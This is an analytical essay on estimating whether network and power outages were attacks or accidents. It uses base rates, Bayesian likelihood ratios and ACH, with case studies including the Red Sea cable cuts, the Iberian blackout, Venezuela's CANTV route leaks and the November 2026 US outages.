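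Some cable breaks can be classed as either hostile or accidental, depending on the rule used. According to Cloudflare's *Q1 2024 Internet disruption summary*, the anchor of the cargo ship Rubymar probably cut three cables in the Red Sea on 24 February 2024, six days after a ballistic missile had damaged the ship. Whoever fired the missile meant to hit the ship, not the cables. ENISA classifies an incident by the event that started the chain. If a storm brings down a power line and the telephone network then fails, for example, ENISA counts the storm as the cause. Under that rule, the Red Sea breaks are hostile because the chain began with the missile. An analyst who asks whether someone meant to cut the cables would class them as accidents. A stray bullet that cut a cable in Texas in September 2025 raises the same problem.

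Cloudflare's reviews from January 2025 to March 2026 describe 30 power failures that disrupted the internet, excluding those caused by storms and earthquakes. Russian strikes caused three of them. Causes of the others included a monkey that touched a transformer in Sri Lanka and a contractor who cut through three high-voltage cables in Gibraltar.

### Choosing the reference class

On those figures, 10% of the power failures were attacks, but all three attacks were in Ukraine. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) also describes a fourth Ukrainian failure, on 31 January 2026, which the energy minister attributed to a technical malfunction that disconnected two major lines at once. So three of the four Ukrainian failures were attacks, and none of the other 26 is known to have been. An analyst who applied the 10% average would badly underestimate the chance of an attack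 in Kharkiv and probably overestimate it in Paraguay.

The table compares the classes for which a count is possible.

| Reference class | Cases | Hostile share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant EU telecom incidents, 2012–2024 | 1,930 | 6% | Reporting thresholds fell over time |
| Significant EU telecom incidents, 2024 | 188 | 8% | Includes theft and vandalism |
| EU telecom incidents due to a third party's failure, 2024 | 65 | 3% | Only two hostile cases |
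| EU telecom cable cuts, 2024 | 41 | 17% | No hostile cases the year before |
| Notable internet disruptions worldwide, 2025, excluding government shutdowns | About 75 | 9% | Many unknown causes |
| Power failures outside Ukraine, January 2025 to March 2026 | 26 | 0% | Some causes never published |
| Power failures in Ukraine, same period | 4 | 75% | Very few cases |
| Large cloud and CDN outages, October to December 2025 | 4 | 0% | Very few cases |
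| Severe outages on Uptime's list, 2025 | 10 | 30% | Chosen as examples |

A narrow class of outages resembles the one in question more closely but contains fewer cases. None of the four cloud and CDN outages in the table was an attack. They occurred at AWS and Azure in October 2025 and at Cloudflare on 18 November and 5 December. Cloudflare traced the December outage to a change in how its software reads requests, which its engineers were making to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. If half of all such outages were attacks, four in a row without one would still happen about 6% of the time, so these four cases on their own cannot rule out a high rate.

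In Europe in 2024, 65 telecom incidents were due to a failure at another company, and only two of those were malicious. Telecom suppliers are not the same as CDNs, but both records suggest that attacks cause few outages. Outside a war zone, a few percent seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a large CDN or cloud outage was an attack. When a single retailer's systems have been down for a week, Uptime's list suggests a much higher starting estimate, though the list is too selective to support a specific figure.

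It is best to choose the class of outages using facts that were known before anyone proposed a cause, such as the kind of service and the country. Otherwise an analyst who already suspects sabotage can keep narrowing the class until it contains mostly sabotage. If she chose the class partly because the country was at war, she can't count the war again as evidence of an attack.

### Severity and missing causes

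The European figures give only weak support to the common assumption that a very large outage is more likely to be an attack. Malicious actions caused 8% of incidents and 11% of lost user hours in 2024, compared with 10% of incidents and 5% of lost hours in 2023. The hours lost to malicious actions barely changed between the two years, but those lost to system failures fell from 3,439 million to 548 million. The average malicious incident in 2024 caused 12 million lost user hours, compared with 5 million for the average system failure and 24 million for the average natural disaster.

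Undisclosed causes are a bigger problem. Of the roughly 75 disruptions in Cloudflare's reviews for 2025, about a dozen have no established cause. In around ten more, a cable broke or developed a fault, but the reviews do not establish what damaged it. The hostile share is 9% if none of these 22 was hostile and 39% if all of them were. Excluding them gives 13%, which would be right only if the unexplained cases were hostile as often as the explained ones.

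The 13% figure may be too low, because an operator that has been hacked may prefer to say nothing. It could also be too high, because attackers with a political cause often want publicity, while a company that has made an embarrassing mistake can restore service without explaining the outage. The Ukrainian Cyber Alliance claimed the attack on Nodex, and Nodex itself blamed Ukrainian hackers. Belson lists five unexplained outages for the second quarter of 2025, including one at the Thai mobile provider TrueMove H, where the local press reported technical errors on the company's servers.

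In other cases the explanations conflict. When Iran's traffic fell by 80% on 5 July 2025, the state telecoms company reported a disruption to international connections, civil society groups suspected a deliberate shutdown, and people on social media argued over whether it was a denial-of-service attack. Cloudflare found no definitive cause. Two weeks later, the Angolan provider Unitel said that road works had damaged a partner's fibre, while local organisations claimed that the government had cut the connection during protests. Routing data gave Unitel's account some support, because the affected networks shared that partner as a provider. Someone compiling a base rate can easily settle such a dispute by accident when assigning each outage a cause. It is safer to put disputed cases in a separate category and report the base rate as a range.

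### When the rates change

A base rate describes the past, so it can mislead when a war starts or attackers change tactics. In March 2026, drones struck AWS data centres in the Gulf. Cloudflare called the strikes unprecedented, so a base rate calculated the day before from past cloud outages would have put the chance of a military strike at about zero.

But some apparent changes come from how incidents are counted. CERT.at (2026), Austria's national computer emergency response team, reported that malicious actions suddenly overtook system failures in the EU-wide incident data for 2025, after years in which system failures dominated. ENISA's graphs included no explanation. CERT.at compared this to hospital statistics in which accidents were always the main reason for emergency treatment until one year half the cases were intentional violence, a change that anyone presenting the figures would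 expect to be asked about.

In October 2024, a new EU law, NIS2, replaced the telecom reporting rules with a scheme that covers many sectors, and ENISA's public statistics group incidents differently from 2025 onward. Suppose a regulator received 200 reports under the old rules, 16 of them malicious. If the new rules bring in another 200 reports, mostly of break-ins that interrupted no service, and 190 of those are malicious, the malicious share rises from 8% to 52% with no increase in outages. It isn't clear whether something like this happened in 2025. Until someone explains the 2025 jump, it would be a mistake to conclude that most European outages are now attacks.

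Two sources can disagree about the direction of a change. In a press release, Cloudflare (2025) said that outages from cable cuts had fallen by nearly 50% in 2025, while those from power failures had doubled. Donnellan and colleagues found that cable damage in the same year was more than double its long-term average. The sources use different comparison periods and methods. Cloudflare looks for drops in traffic, while Uptime collects public reports. A cut that slows a country's connections without stopping them may make the news but barely reduce traffic.

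When the change is real, an analyst can adjust the base rate instead of abandoning it. A war makes attacks more frequent, but software bugs and contractors' mistakes still cause outages at much the same rate. The European data for 2024 include 15 malicious incidents and 173 others. If attacks became *k* times as frequent and nothing else changed, the malicious share would be 15*k* / (15*k* + 173). It would be 15% with twice as many attacks and 30% with five times as many. Attacks would have to become about 12 times as frequent before a typical outage was more likely than not to be malicious.

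The same formula helps with reports of new tactics. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger) found disruptive elements in over 69% of the cyber operations attributed to Russian actors, up from 55%. This is the share of operations that are disruptive, not the share of outages that are attacks. If the number of operations stayed the same, disruptive ones became about a quarter more common. Even if every malicious incident in the European data were of this kind, *k* would be 1.25 and the hostile share would rise only from 8% to about 10%. The calculation excludes an attack on the Polish power grid that the paper describes as severe, because defenders stopped it before it could do wide damage.

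In a new war nobody knows *k*, so the analyst has to estimate it from the first cases. One way is to keep the old record but give it less weight. Suppose that 8% of a country's past outages were attacks, and that in the first weeks of a war investigators establish the causes of ten outages, six of which were attacks. If she counts the old record as 25 outages, two of them attacks, the new estimate is (2 + 6) / (25 + 10), or 23%. If she thinks the war has changed nearly everything and counts the old record as only five outages, the estimate is 43%. The calculation doesn't determine which weight is right, but stating the weight lets others see how much the estimate depends on it.

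Early tallies also tend to overstate the share of outages caused by attacks. Witnesses can identify a drone strike within hours, while an operator may need weeks to trace a software fault, so attacks are counted first.

The adjustment should cover only the places and services that the war has put at risk. After 1 March 2026, the starting estimate should have been much higher for a new failure at an AWS data centre in Bahrain, and the Bahrain region was disrupted again on 23 March after further drone activity. The strikes gave little reason to raise the estimate for a data centre in Virginia. Ordinary faults also continue inside a war zone, as Ukraine's grid malfunction in January showed.

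## Weighing the clues about one outage

Suppose a mobile network in a peaceful European country fails one Tuesday afternoon. An analyst can start from the European telecom record for 2024, with its 15 hostile incidents and 173 others, which puts the chance of an attack at about 8%. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, tells her how far each new clue should move that figure. It is simplest when written with odds:

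posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before she considers the clue, here 15:173, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if there was an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there wasn't. A ratio above 1 makes an attack more likely, a ratio below 1 makes a fault more likely, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Odds of *a*:*b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

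On Tuesday evening a group of hackers claims responsibility. Assume that such claims follow 20% of attacks and 2% of other outages, so a claim is 10 times as likely after an attack. The odds of an attack then rise from 15:173 to 150:173, or about 46%. The probability isn't higher because attacks are so much rarer than other outages. Groups would claim 3 of the 15 attacks and about 3.5 of the 173 other outages, so slightly more than half of all claims would be false.

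A week later, the operator publishes a detailed post-mortem that traces the failure to a faulty software update. If such a document is twenty times more likely after a fault than after an attack, the likelihood ratio is 1/20, the odds of an attack fall to 7.5:173, and the probability drops to about 4%. She would have reached the same figure if the post-mortem had come out before the claim.

Nobody has measured either ratio. They are illustrative, and the answer moves a good deal when they change:

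| How many times likelier the claim is after an attack | After the claim | After a post-mortem 5 times likelier after a fault | 20 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 46% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| 30 | 72% | 34% | 12% | 3% |

The starting odds matter too. In a war zone where half of all outages are attacks, the original two ratios would give a 91% probability of an attack after the claim and 33% after the post-mortem.

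### One claim repeated three times

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the clues are independent once the cause is known. Suppose three news sites report the group's claim, and the analyst treats the stories as three separate clues, each with a ratio of 10. She would multiply the odds by 1,000 and get 15,000:173, or a probability of about 99%. The post-mortem would then lower that only to 81%.

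The ratio for the second story is how much more likely the second site is to report the claim if the group is telling the truth than if it isn't, given that the claim is already public. If the site simply copies the news, it is equally likely to report the claim either way, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 46%. The ratio would be higher if the site had found its own witness inside the operator.

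During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, several outlets reported that REN, Portugal's grid operator, had blamed a "rare atmospheric phenomenon". *Disinformation about the blackout went around the world*, by the Spanish fact-checking site Maldita.es, lists the story on the Chinese state channel CGTN at 16:01, Sky News at 16:03, the BBC at 16:07 and CNN Portugal at 16:08. CNN Portugal cited a Reuters alert, while Sky News and the BBC didn't make their source clear. According to Euronews (2025), REN said it had never issued the statement, and Reuters and other outlets corrected their reports. The four broadcasters' agreement within seven minutes probably reflected a single, mistaken source.

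Clues can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. A group that wants publicity may be more inclined to claim responsibility for accidental outages during an election campaign. An analyst who treats the election and the claim as independent evidence would then overestimate the chance of an attack.

### What the usual clues are worth

Few likelihood ratios for outages have been measured. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) provides the best ones. It compared national internet shutdowns that governments ordered with outages they didn't order, between January 2018 and August 2021. The study doesn't cover outside attackers, so its ratios can't be assumed to apply to them. Myanmar, Syria and Iraq also account for 143 of the 182 shutdowns whose timing the study analysed.

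**Timing near a political event.** On an election day, a given country had a 1.6% chance of a shutdown and a 0.3% chance of an ordinary outage. On other days the chances were 0.1% and 0.2%. An election therefore multiplied the odds of a shutdown against an ordinary outage by about ten, from 1:2 to 16:3. Protests multiplied them by four or five. Part of this may come from how people classify outages, because campaigners and journalists look harder at one that happens during a vote. Governments also have an obvious reason to cut communications on a particular day. The multiplier is probably smaller for an outside attacker, and it falls towards 1 if the analyst looked for a suitable event after the outage.

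Repeated outages are weak evidence that an outage was deliberate, since fragile networks keep failing. Of the countries that had an ordinary outage, 72% had at least one more during the study, compared with 50% of those that had a shutdown. An interval of an exact number of days is much stronger evidence. About 68% of shutdowns began exactly one, two, three or four days after the previous one, compared with 0.17% of ordinary outages, a ratio of about 400. But a regular interval only suggests that something is running on a schedule, and it could be a computer program, like the query that ran every five minutes in Cloudflare's November 2025 outage.

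Looking at what fails each time is often more helpful. In the Cloudflare outage, ThousandEyes noticed that the components used to challenge suspected bots were missing from responses rather than partly loaded. This indicated that software was failing as it started up, which makes a fault more likely than an attack, although a saboteur inside the company could have caused the same failure.

Operators schedule risky maintenance for hours when few customers are awake, so an outage in those hours is less likely to be an attack. APNIC's *When the Internet goes down* (2018) describes a year of disruptions at the seven largest American broadband providers. At six of them, between 54% and 75% of the affected address blocks lost service only between midnight and 6 a.m. from Monday to Friday, hours that make up 18% of the week. If 60% of faults but only 18% of attacks began in that window, an outage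 that began then would lower the starting 8% probability of an attack to between 2% and 3%.

Those figures mostly describe small disruptions, however, and an attacker may also prefer the night. About 72% of the government shutdowns that Bischof and colleagues studied began between midnight and 6 a.m. A nighttime start is therefore only modest evidence of a fault. It would be much stronger evidence if the operator had announced work on the affected equipment beforehand.

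**Geographic pattern.** When several operators lose service in one area, they probably share a physical cause such as a storm, a power failure or a broken cable. If one operator fails everywhere while its neighbours are fine, the cause is probably in its own systems. Neither pattern shows intent. A cut cable is slight evidence of an attack. In the European data for 2024, 8% of all incidents were hostile, compared with 17% of those involving cable cuts, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. But if investigators have already excluded storms and equipment failures, the only remaining alternative to an attack is human error. Naydenov and colleagues report that cable cuts made up 40% of human-error incidents and 46% of malicious ones, so the cut is then almost no help in choosing between the two, and an analyst would need to know how the cable was cut. An analyst who started from a base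 rate for cable cuts has already included this evidence and can't count it again.

On the day of the Iberian blackout, a group called Dark Storm claimed that it and another group, NoName057, had cut the power. The security company ZeroFox considered this unlikely in its *Flash Report* (2025). Dark Storm mainly carried out denial-of-service attacks and very probably lacked the ability to black out two countries. It also had a history of exaggerated and probably false claims, and it followed this one by advertising a discount on its attack services. NoName057 had not claimed any part through its own channels.

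A claim of responsibility is stronger evidence of an attack when groups rarely claim outages they didn't cause. A blackout affecting some 55 million people will almost certainly attract a false claim, but a fault at a small provider may not. If a group claims every famous outage, its claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The ratio can be far above 10 if the claimant publishes the operator's internal files or described the outage before it happened.

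**Motive.** According to a column in SC Media, people suspected revenge in the Cloudflare case because the company had recently blocked some of the largest traffic floods on record, including one of 7.3 terabits per second. The motive was real, but it had existed for months and would also have been present on a day when the company broke its own software. Motive helps the analyst choose a base rate for that kind of target, because some organisations attract more attacks than others, but it adds little after that.

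**An early official denial.** While still investigating the blackout, Spain's government denied that a cyberattack had caused it. The denial held up, and in June the energy minister said that the inquiry had found no evidence of a cyberattack, as doi.dk's *Spanish study* (2025) reported. An early denial still deserves only modest weight, because officials who don't yet know the cause may want to calm people. If governments denied an attack after 90% of faults and 60% of attacks, a denial would lower an 8% probability of an attack to about 5%.

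A detailed explanation is much stronger evidence. Cloudflare published the database query that went wrong, the resulting error message and a timeline beginning with the permissions change at 11:05. A company inventing such an account would have to make it fit what outsiders had measured and what its own engineers knew.

**Silence.** An operator's silence in the first hours carries almost no information, since operators usually don't know the cause yet, but it leaves room for rumours. Essential Business' *First posts blaming Russia for April 28 blackout came from Portugal* reports that researchers at the university ISCTE criticised the lack of effective official communication early in the blackout. A false CNN article claiming that the president of the European Commission had blamed Russia appeared 23 minutes after the power went out. Months of silence can mean more, depending on the operator's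 habits. If a company that explains every fault within a week publishes nothing this time, its silence points towards an attack or a legal dispute, whereas silence from a company that never explains its faults isn't a clue.

### When absence of evidence counts

Finding no trace of an attack makes an attack much less likely only if it would probably have left a trace that somebody would have found. Suppose an instrument detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of faults. If it detects nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.99, and an 8% probability of attack falls to about 1%. If the instrument detects only 10% of attacks, with the same false alarm rate, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, and the probability falls only from 8% to about 7%.

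If a large network telescope records no sign of an attack, a big flood with randomly forged addresses is very unlikely. This hardly changes the chance that an intruder deleted the operator's configuration, because no telescope could detect that. Investigators who search the operator's complete logs and find no intrusion have good evidence against one, but a lack of proof in the newspapers is not good evidence, especially on the first day.

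In Bischof and colleagues' data, the absence of some signals is evidence against a shutdown. Stray traffic from the country fell visibly in 96% of shutdowns and 65% of other outages, so the absence of a fall multiplies the odds of an ordinary outage by about nine. Routing data seem to offer an even better test. Announced routes fell in all but one of the 182 shutdowns and in 92% of the other outages, so routes that stay up multiply those odds by about fifteen.

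This would have badly misled anyone who applied it to Iran's 2026 shutdowns, when the routes stayed up. The ratio of fifteen was based on a single exception, and it held only while governments kept using the same method.

### Attacks disguised as faults

A capable attacker might make sabotage look like a bug or a clumsy mistake. That possibility can make innocent-looking data weaker evidence for a fault, but it can't make them evidence for an attack.

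Suppose that 95% of faults produce innocent-looking data, but only 20% of undisguised attacks do. If no attacker uses disguise, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.95, and innocent-looking data lower the probability of an attack from 8% to about 2%. Now suppose that half of all attackers imitate faults perfectly. Their attacks produce innocent-looking data 95% of the time, which raises the average for all attacks to 57.5%. The ratio rises to 0.575 / 0.95, and the same data lower the probability only to 5%. If every attacker imitated faults perfectly, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 8%.

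Innocent-looking data would raise the probability of an attack above 8% only if such data were more common after attacks than after faults. That can happen in special cases. Real faults usually leave messy logs, so a gap of exactly the right length in an otherwise complete log could be suspicious. But then the analyst has a specific clue, and can estimate how much more common it is after attacks than after faults, rather than just the general point that attackers are clever. She also can't treat both suspicious and innocent-looking data as signs of an attack, because if one result would raise the probability, the opposite result has to lower it.

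The objection is stronger when applied to the base rate. If past investigators mistook some disguised attacks for faults, the 8% is too low. For instance, if 17 of the 173 incidents judged non-hostile were actually attacks, the odds would be 32 to 156, a probability of 17%. This is a legitimate reason to start higher, but it requires evidence that investigators miss attacks at about that rate, because the possibility alone isn't enough to set a figure.

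The disguise theory also fits poorly with some of the other clues. An attacker who works hard to make an outage look accidental is unlikely to boast about it that evening. So in the invented telecom case, someone who discounts the post-mortem on the theory that an attacker disguised the outage should give much less weight to the hackers' claim.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain teach a different way of weighing clues, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

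The analyst lists all plausible explanations as columns of a table and the evidence as rows. In each cell she rates how consistent the evidence is with the explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). She removes evidence that doesn't distinguish between the explanations, then adds up only the negative scores for each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. She then checks whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items, reports her conclusions and lists future observations that could change them.

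*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) criticises how analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) scores explanations. An explanation with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, because ACH ignores positive ratings. ACH also has no step for base rates. In the telecom case on Tuesday evening, the hackers' claim might score +1 under "attack" and −1 under "fault". ACH would rank an attack first whether groups falsely claim 2% of faults or 10%. If attackers still claim 20% of attacks, Bayes' rule gives a fault a probability of 54% at the 2% rate and 85% at the 10% rate, so a fault would be the likelier explanation in both cases.

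The same researchers tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new. They randomly assigned half to a half-day training session and told them to use ACH, while the others worked however they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, from 5% to 45%, and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he came from the Conda tribe, which made up only 30% of the population.

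ACH did not help the analysts find the answer. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that 9 of 25 analysts using ACH chose the correct tribe, the Conda, compared with 8 of 24 in the untrained group. Only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of 25 in the untrained group. The ACH users' probability estimates missed the correct values by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the untrained group and 33 for random guesses. The difference between the two groups' estimates could be due to chance.

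The ACH users were much better at recognising which characteristics were informative. Their usefulness ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 in the other group. This didn't lead to better probability estimates, as one would expect from a method that makes people examine each clue and then combines the results badly.

One experiment with 50 people can't settle whether ACH helps, and its puzzle, with exact percentages, was tidier than a real outage. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real work, and again found no advantage for ACH. A little evidence does favor ACH. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment with 24 participants in which it reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no experience of analysis.

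The table of explanations is still worth drawing up, because an analyst who fills it in has to consider each clue under every explanation. She can replace the consistency scores with estimates of how probable each clue would be if the explanation were true, put the base rates in the top row, and multiply down each column.

She can also ask colleagues for their estimates. In the tribe experiment, the analysts' probabilities for four mutually exclusive possibilities added up, on average, to well over 100%. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's figures to total 100%, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Groups of two or three were enough for most of the gain from averaging. However, much of that gain came from cancelling out extreme answers, and averaging improved random guesses by a similar amount. Averaging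 also helped analysts put the four tribes in the right order, which it did not do for random guesses.

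## Coincidences and clusters: Venezuela in January 2026 and the United States in November 2026

An odd network event just before a military raid looks suspicious, and so does a week in which several large organisations fail one after another. How suspicious we should be depends on how often such coincidences happen by chance. Two episodes in 2026 have enough data for a rough estimate.

### The Venezuelan route leaks

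On 2 January 2026, Cloudflare Radar reported route leaks by CANTV, Venezuela's state-run telecoms company. Within a day, American forces had struck the country and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. A cybersecurity engineer later found the leaks in Radar's data. He wrote about "BGP shenanigans" in a newsletter and suggested that a government could use such a leak to gather intelligence. In Cloudflare's reply, *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, Herdes agreed that CANTV had leaked routes but thought bad configuration was a more likely cause than spying.

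Radar checks paths against the valley-free rule, which follows from how networks pay each other. Customers pay providers, while two peers exchange their customers' traffic for free. Providers tell their customers about every route they know. Customers tell their providers only about their own addresses and those of their own customers, because they have no reason to carry traffic between two companies they are paying. In a diagram with providers above customers, a proper path climbs, crosses at most one link between peers, and then descends. A path that descends to a customer and climbs again has a valley, which means that customer has leaked a route.

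CANTV's path had a valley because CANTV learned the route from one of its providers, the Italian company Sparkle, and announced it to another, the Colombian company GlobeNet. The affected addresses belonged to Dayco Telecom, another Venezuelan company.

The engineer also found it notable that Sparkle did not fully check whether networks were entitled to the addresses they announced. Herdes replied that this check would have made no difference. It tests only which network a route starts from, and this route correctly started from Dayco.

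Herdes also gave two reasons to doubt that the leak was meant for spying. First, CANTV was already one of Dayco's providers, so it could have attracted Dayco's traffic with an ordinary announcement. Only about 10% of the vantage points saw a direct link between the two companies, but nearly all of those showed CANTV as the provider. Second, CANTV had repeated its own network number nine times in the leaked path. Routers prefer shorter paths when other things are equal, so operators pad a path like this to push traffic elsewhere, while an eavesdropper would want to attract it.

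The padding did not stop GlobeNet from using the route, however. Doug Madory, who had explained the burst of announcements at Optus, later published a log of GlobeNet's routes in his article for APNIC. At 15:40 UTC, GlobeNet switched from a path of only four networks to the padded one within 0.3 seconds, probably because networks usually prefer routes from paying customers, whatever their length. The padding could still have made networks further away less likely to use the route, and it is still hard to see why a spy would have added it.

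CANTV's record is better evidence, because Radar had reported eleven leaks by the company since the beginning of December, many of them much like this one. Herdes suggested that CANTV's filter might check only whether an address was on a list of its customers' addresses, not whether the route came directly from the customer. In that case, if Dayco's direct route disappeared, CANTV would pass on an indirect route to the same addresses. The leaks of 2 January came about an hour apart, between 15:30 and 17:45 UTC, which suggested to him that the network was having technical trouble.

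Madory found signs of that trouble. One of the affected address blocks had dropped out of the routing tables briefly at 15:35 and again at 16:31. The leak the engineer had highlighted appeared at 15:40, as the block was recovering from the first interruption, and GlobeNet used that route for about 30 seconds. GlobeNet then returned to a slightly different leaked route, through another of CANTV's providers, which had been in place before the interruption. So the highlighted leak was a brief by-product of routers searching for a path, but CANTV had already been leaking routes to the same addresses.

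Neither analyst could establish why CANTV's routers behaved this way, and Herdes wrote that it was "impossible to determine definitively what happened". Public routing data could not show the cause, or whether anyone copied traffic on its way through. The earlier leaks make a long-standing fault more likely, but an intruder who had been inside CANTV since December could also have caused them.

### How often to expect a coincidence

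If events happen independently at an average rate of *r* per day, the probability of at least one in a window of *t* days is

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

where e is about 2.718. To see why, divide the window into *n* tiny slices, each with a probability *rt*/*n* of containing an event. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − *rt*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches e^(−*rt*) as the slices shrink. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one event.

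Eleven leaks in about 35 days is 0.31 a day, so any one day had about a 27% chance of at least one leak. The engineer would presumably have been just as struck by a leak on the day of the raid or the day after. The chance of at least one leak in those three days is 61%.

These figures are a little too high because CANTV's leaks were not independent. Several came on the same afternoon, so fewer days had a leak than if the eleven had occurred independently. The estimate is also better without the leaks that prompted the question. If three of the eleven happened on 2 January, the other eight give a rate of 0.24 a day and a 21% chance of a leak on any single day.

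CANTV's leak on the day before the raid is weak evidence of a secret operation against Venezuela's networks. An ordinary day had roughly a one-in-four chance of a leak, so even if such an operation would certainly have produced a visible leak that day, the leak would be only about four times as likely with an operation as without one. An analyst who started with a 1% probability of an operation should end with about 4%, or less if the operation might have left no visible leak.

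The more indicators an analyst checks, the more likely she is to find a coincidence. After a raid, she can look at route leaks, hijacks, traffic volumes, DNS queries and attack reports, for several networks and over several days. Suppose she checks 20 independent indicators, each of which looks odd 5% of the time. Even if nothing has happened, she has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one that looks odd. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, she would have to ignore anything that happens more than about 0.25% of the time. Real indicators often move together, which lowers the 64%, but readers can't correct for the number of checks unless she reports how many indicators she checked as well as the odd one.

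### Six days in November

The American outages of November 2026 raise a similar problem with more events. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) collected most of the organisations' explanations. The table adds the causes that Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described in more detail elsewhere.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
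|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Exchange email, for almost 18 hours | A software bug, extra traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | FAA | The air traffic control network; no departures for over four hours | An equipment installation that flooded the network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transactions, including some with other banks | A "software bug" |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Applications that pilots use | A "technology issue" |
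| 17 November | Apple | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-in on its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network, which slowed down | Scheduled maintenance |

United and Marriott have said almost nothing about what went wrong, and Chase has said little more. Microsoft and the FAA have given much fuller accounts.

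Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, published the company's explanation on 16 November. A code change in July had introduced a bug that made parts of a program wait for each other under heavy load. Microsoft's tests missed it because they ran on smaller servers, with fewer processor cores competing for the same resource. About fifteen hours before the outage, Microsoft moved traffic from its chat service, Teams, onto the network gateway that Exchange used. Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was already out of service. When American traffic peaked, servers began to fail, and each failure sent more traffic to the rest. More than 80% of the servers eventually stopped responding.

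In Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), Madory checked part of Lamanna's account against traffic data from many broadband providers. Exchange traffic collapsed first in Santiago and Chicago, at 17:33 to 17:34 UTC, and then in most of the United States and Canada within eight minutes. An hour after the outage began, Exchange traffic was down 84% worldwide. Traffic to Teams and several other Microsoft services followed its normal daily pattern, which fits Lamanna's statement that they could switch to other routes while Exchange could not. The data could not confirm the July bug or the missing capacity.

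Attempts to connect to Exchange rose as much as 68% above normal, while responses fell to about 73% below normal. This pattern looks like an attack, but the extra attempts came from Outlook programs and phones that kept retrying. The retries also prolonged the outage, because waiting users immediately overwhelmed servers that came back. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the load from waiting users keeps a system down even after the original fault has gone.

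The FAA's network problems began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November and spread to 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the FAA's early findings pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilised the FAA's old equipment. The network recovered once L3Harris blocked both sites.

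NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a technician had tried and failed to install the equipment on 21 October. When the technician returned on 13 November, he did not know that the fibre-optic line he was connecting to had a fault, which prevented the router from being configured properly. He forced the change through, which set off a "firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes this as a preliminary root cause.

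The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre, and said it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, the maker of the new device, said that the device had worked exactly as configured and that HPE was not the manufacturer L3Harris had asked. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that Cisco, which made the older routers, would not comment. Bedford also spoke of a "design flaw" that appeared only when three things went wrong together, which might explain why 68 similar installations had caused no trouble. Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that inadequate network monitoring had contributed.

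This dispute makes an attack less likely. L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise would have escaped much of the blame if hackers had caused the flood, but neither has said so. The government's account deserves more caution, because it was asking Congress for money to replace old equipment and raised its request from $30 billion to $50 billion after the outage. In 2009, a technician from Harris, one of L3Harris's predecessors, caused an earlier FAA outage by misconfiguring a router, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

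### Officials and dissenters

On 18 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) also quotes the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, as saying that they had nothing to do with a hostile actor and each had a different cause. Rubio's claim is broader than Clayton's, because Clayton's does not rule out a lone criminal behind one of the outages. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, testified that the outages were unrelated and cyberattacks had not caused them, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*.

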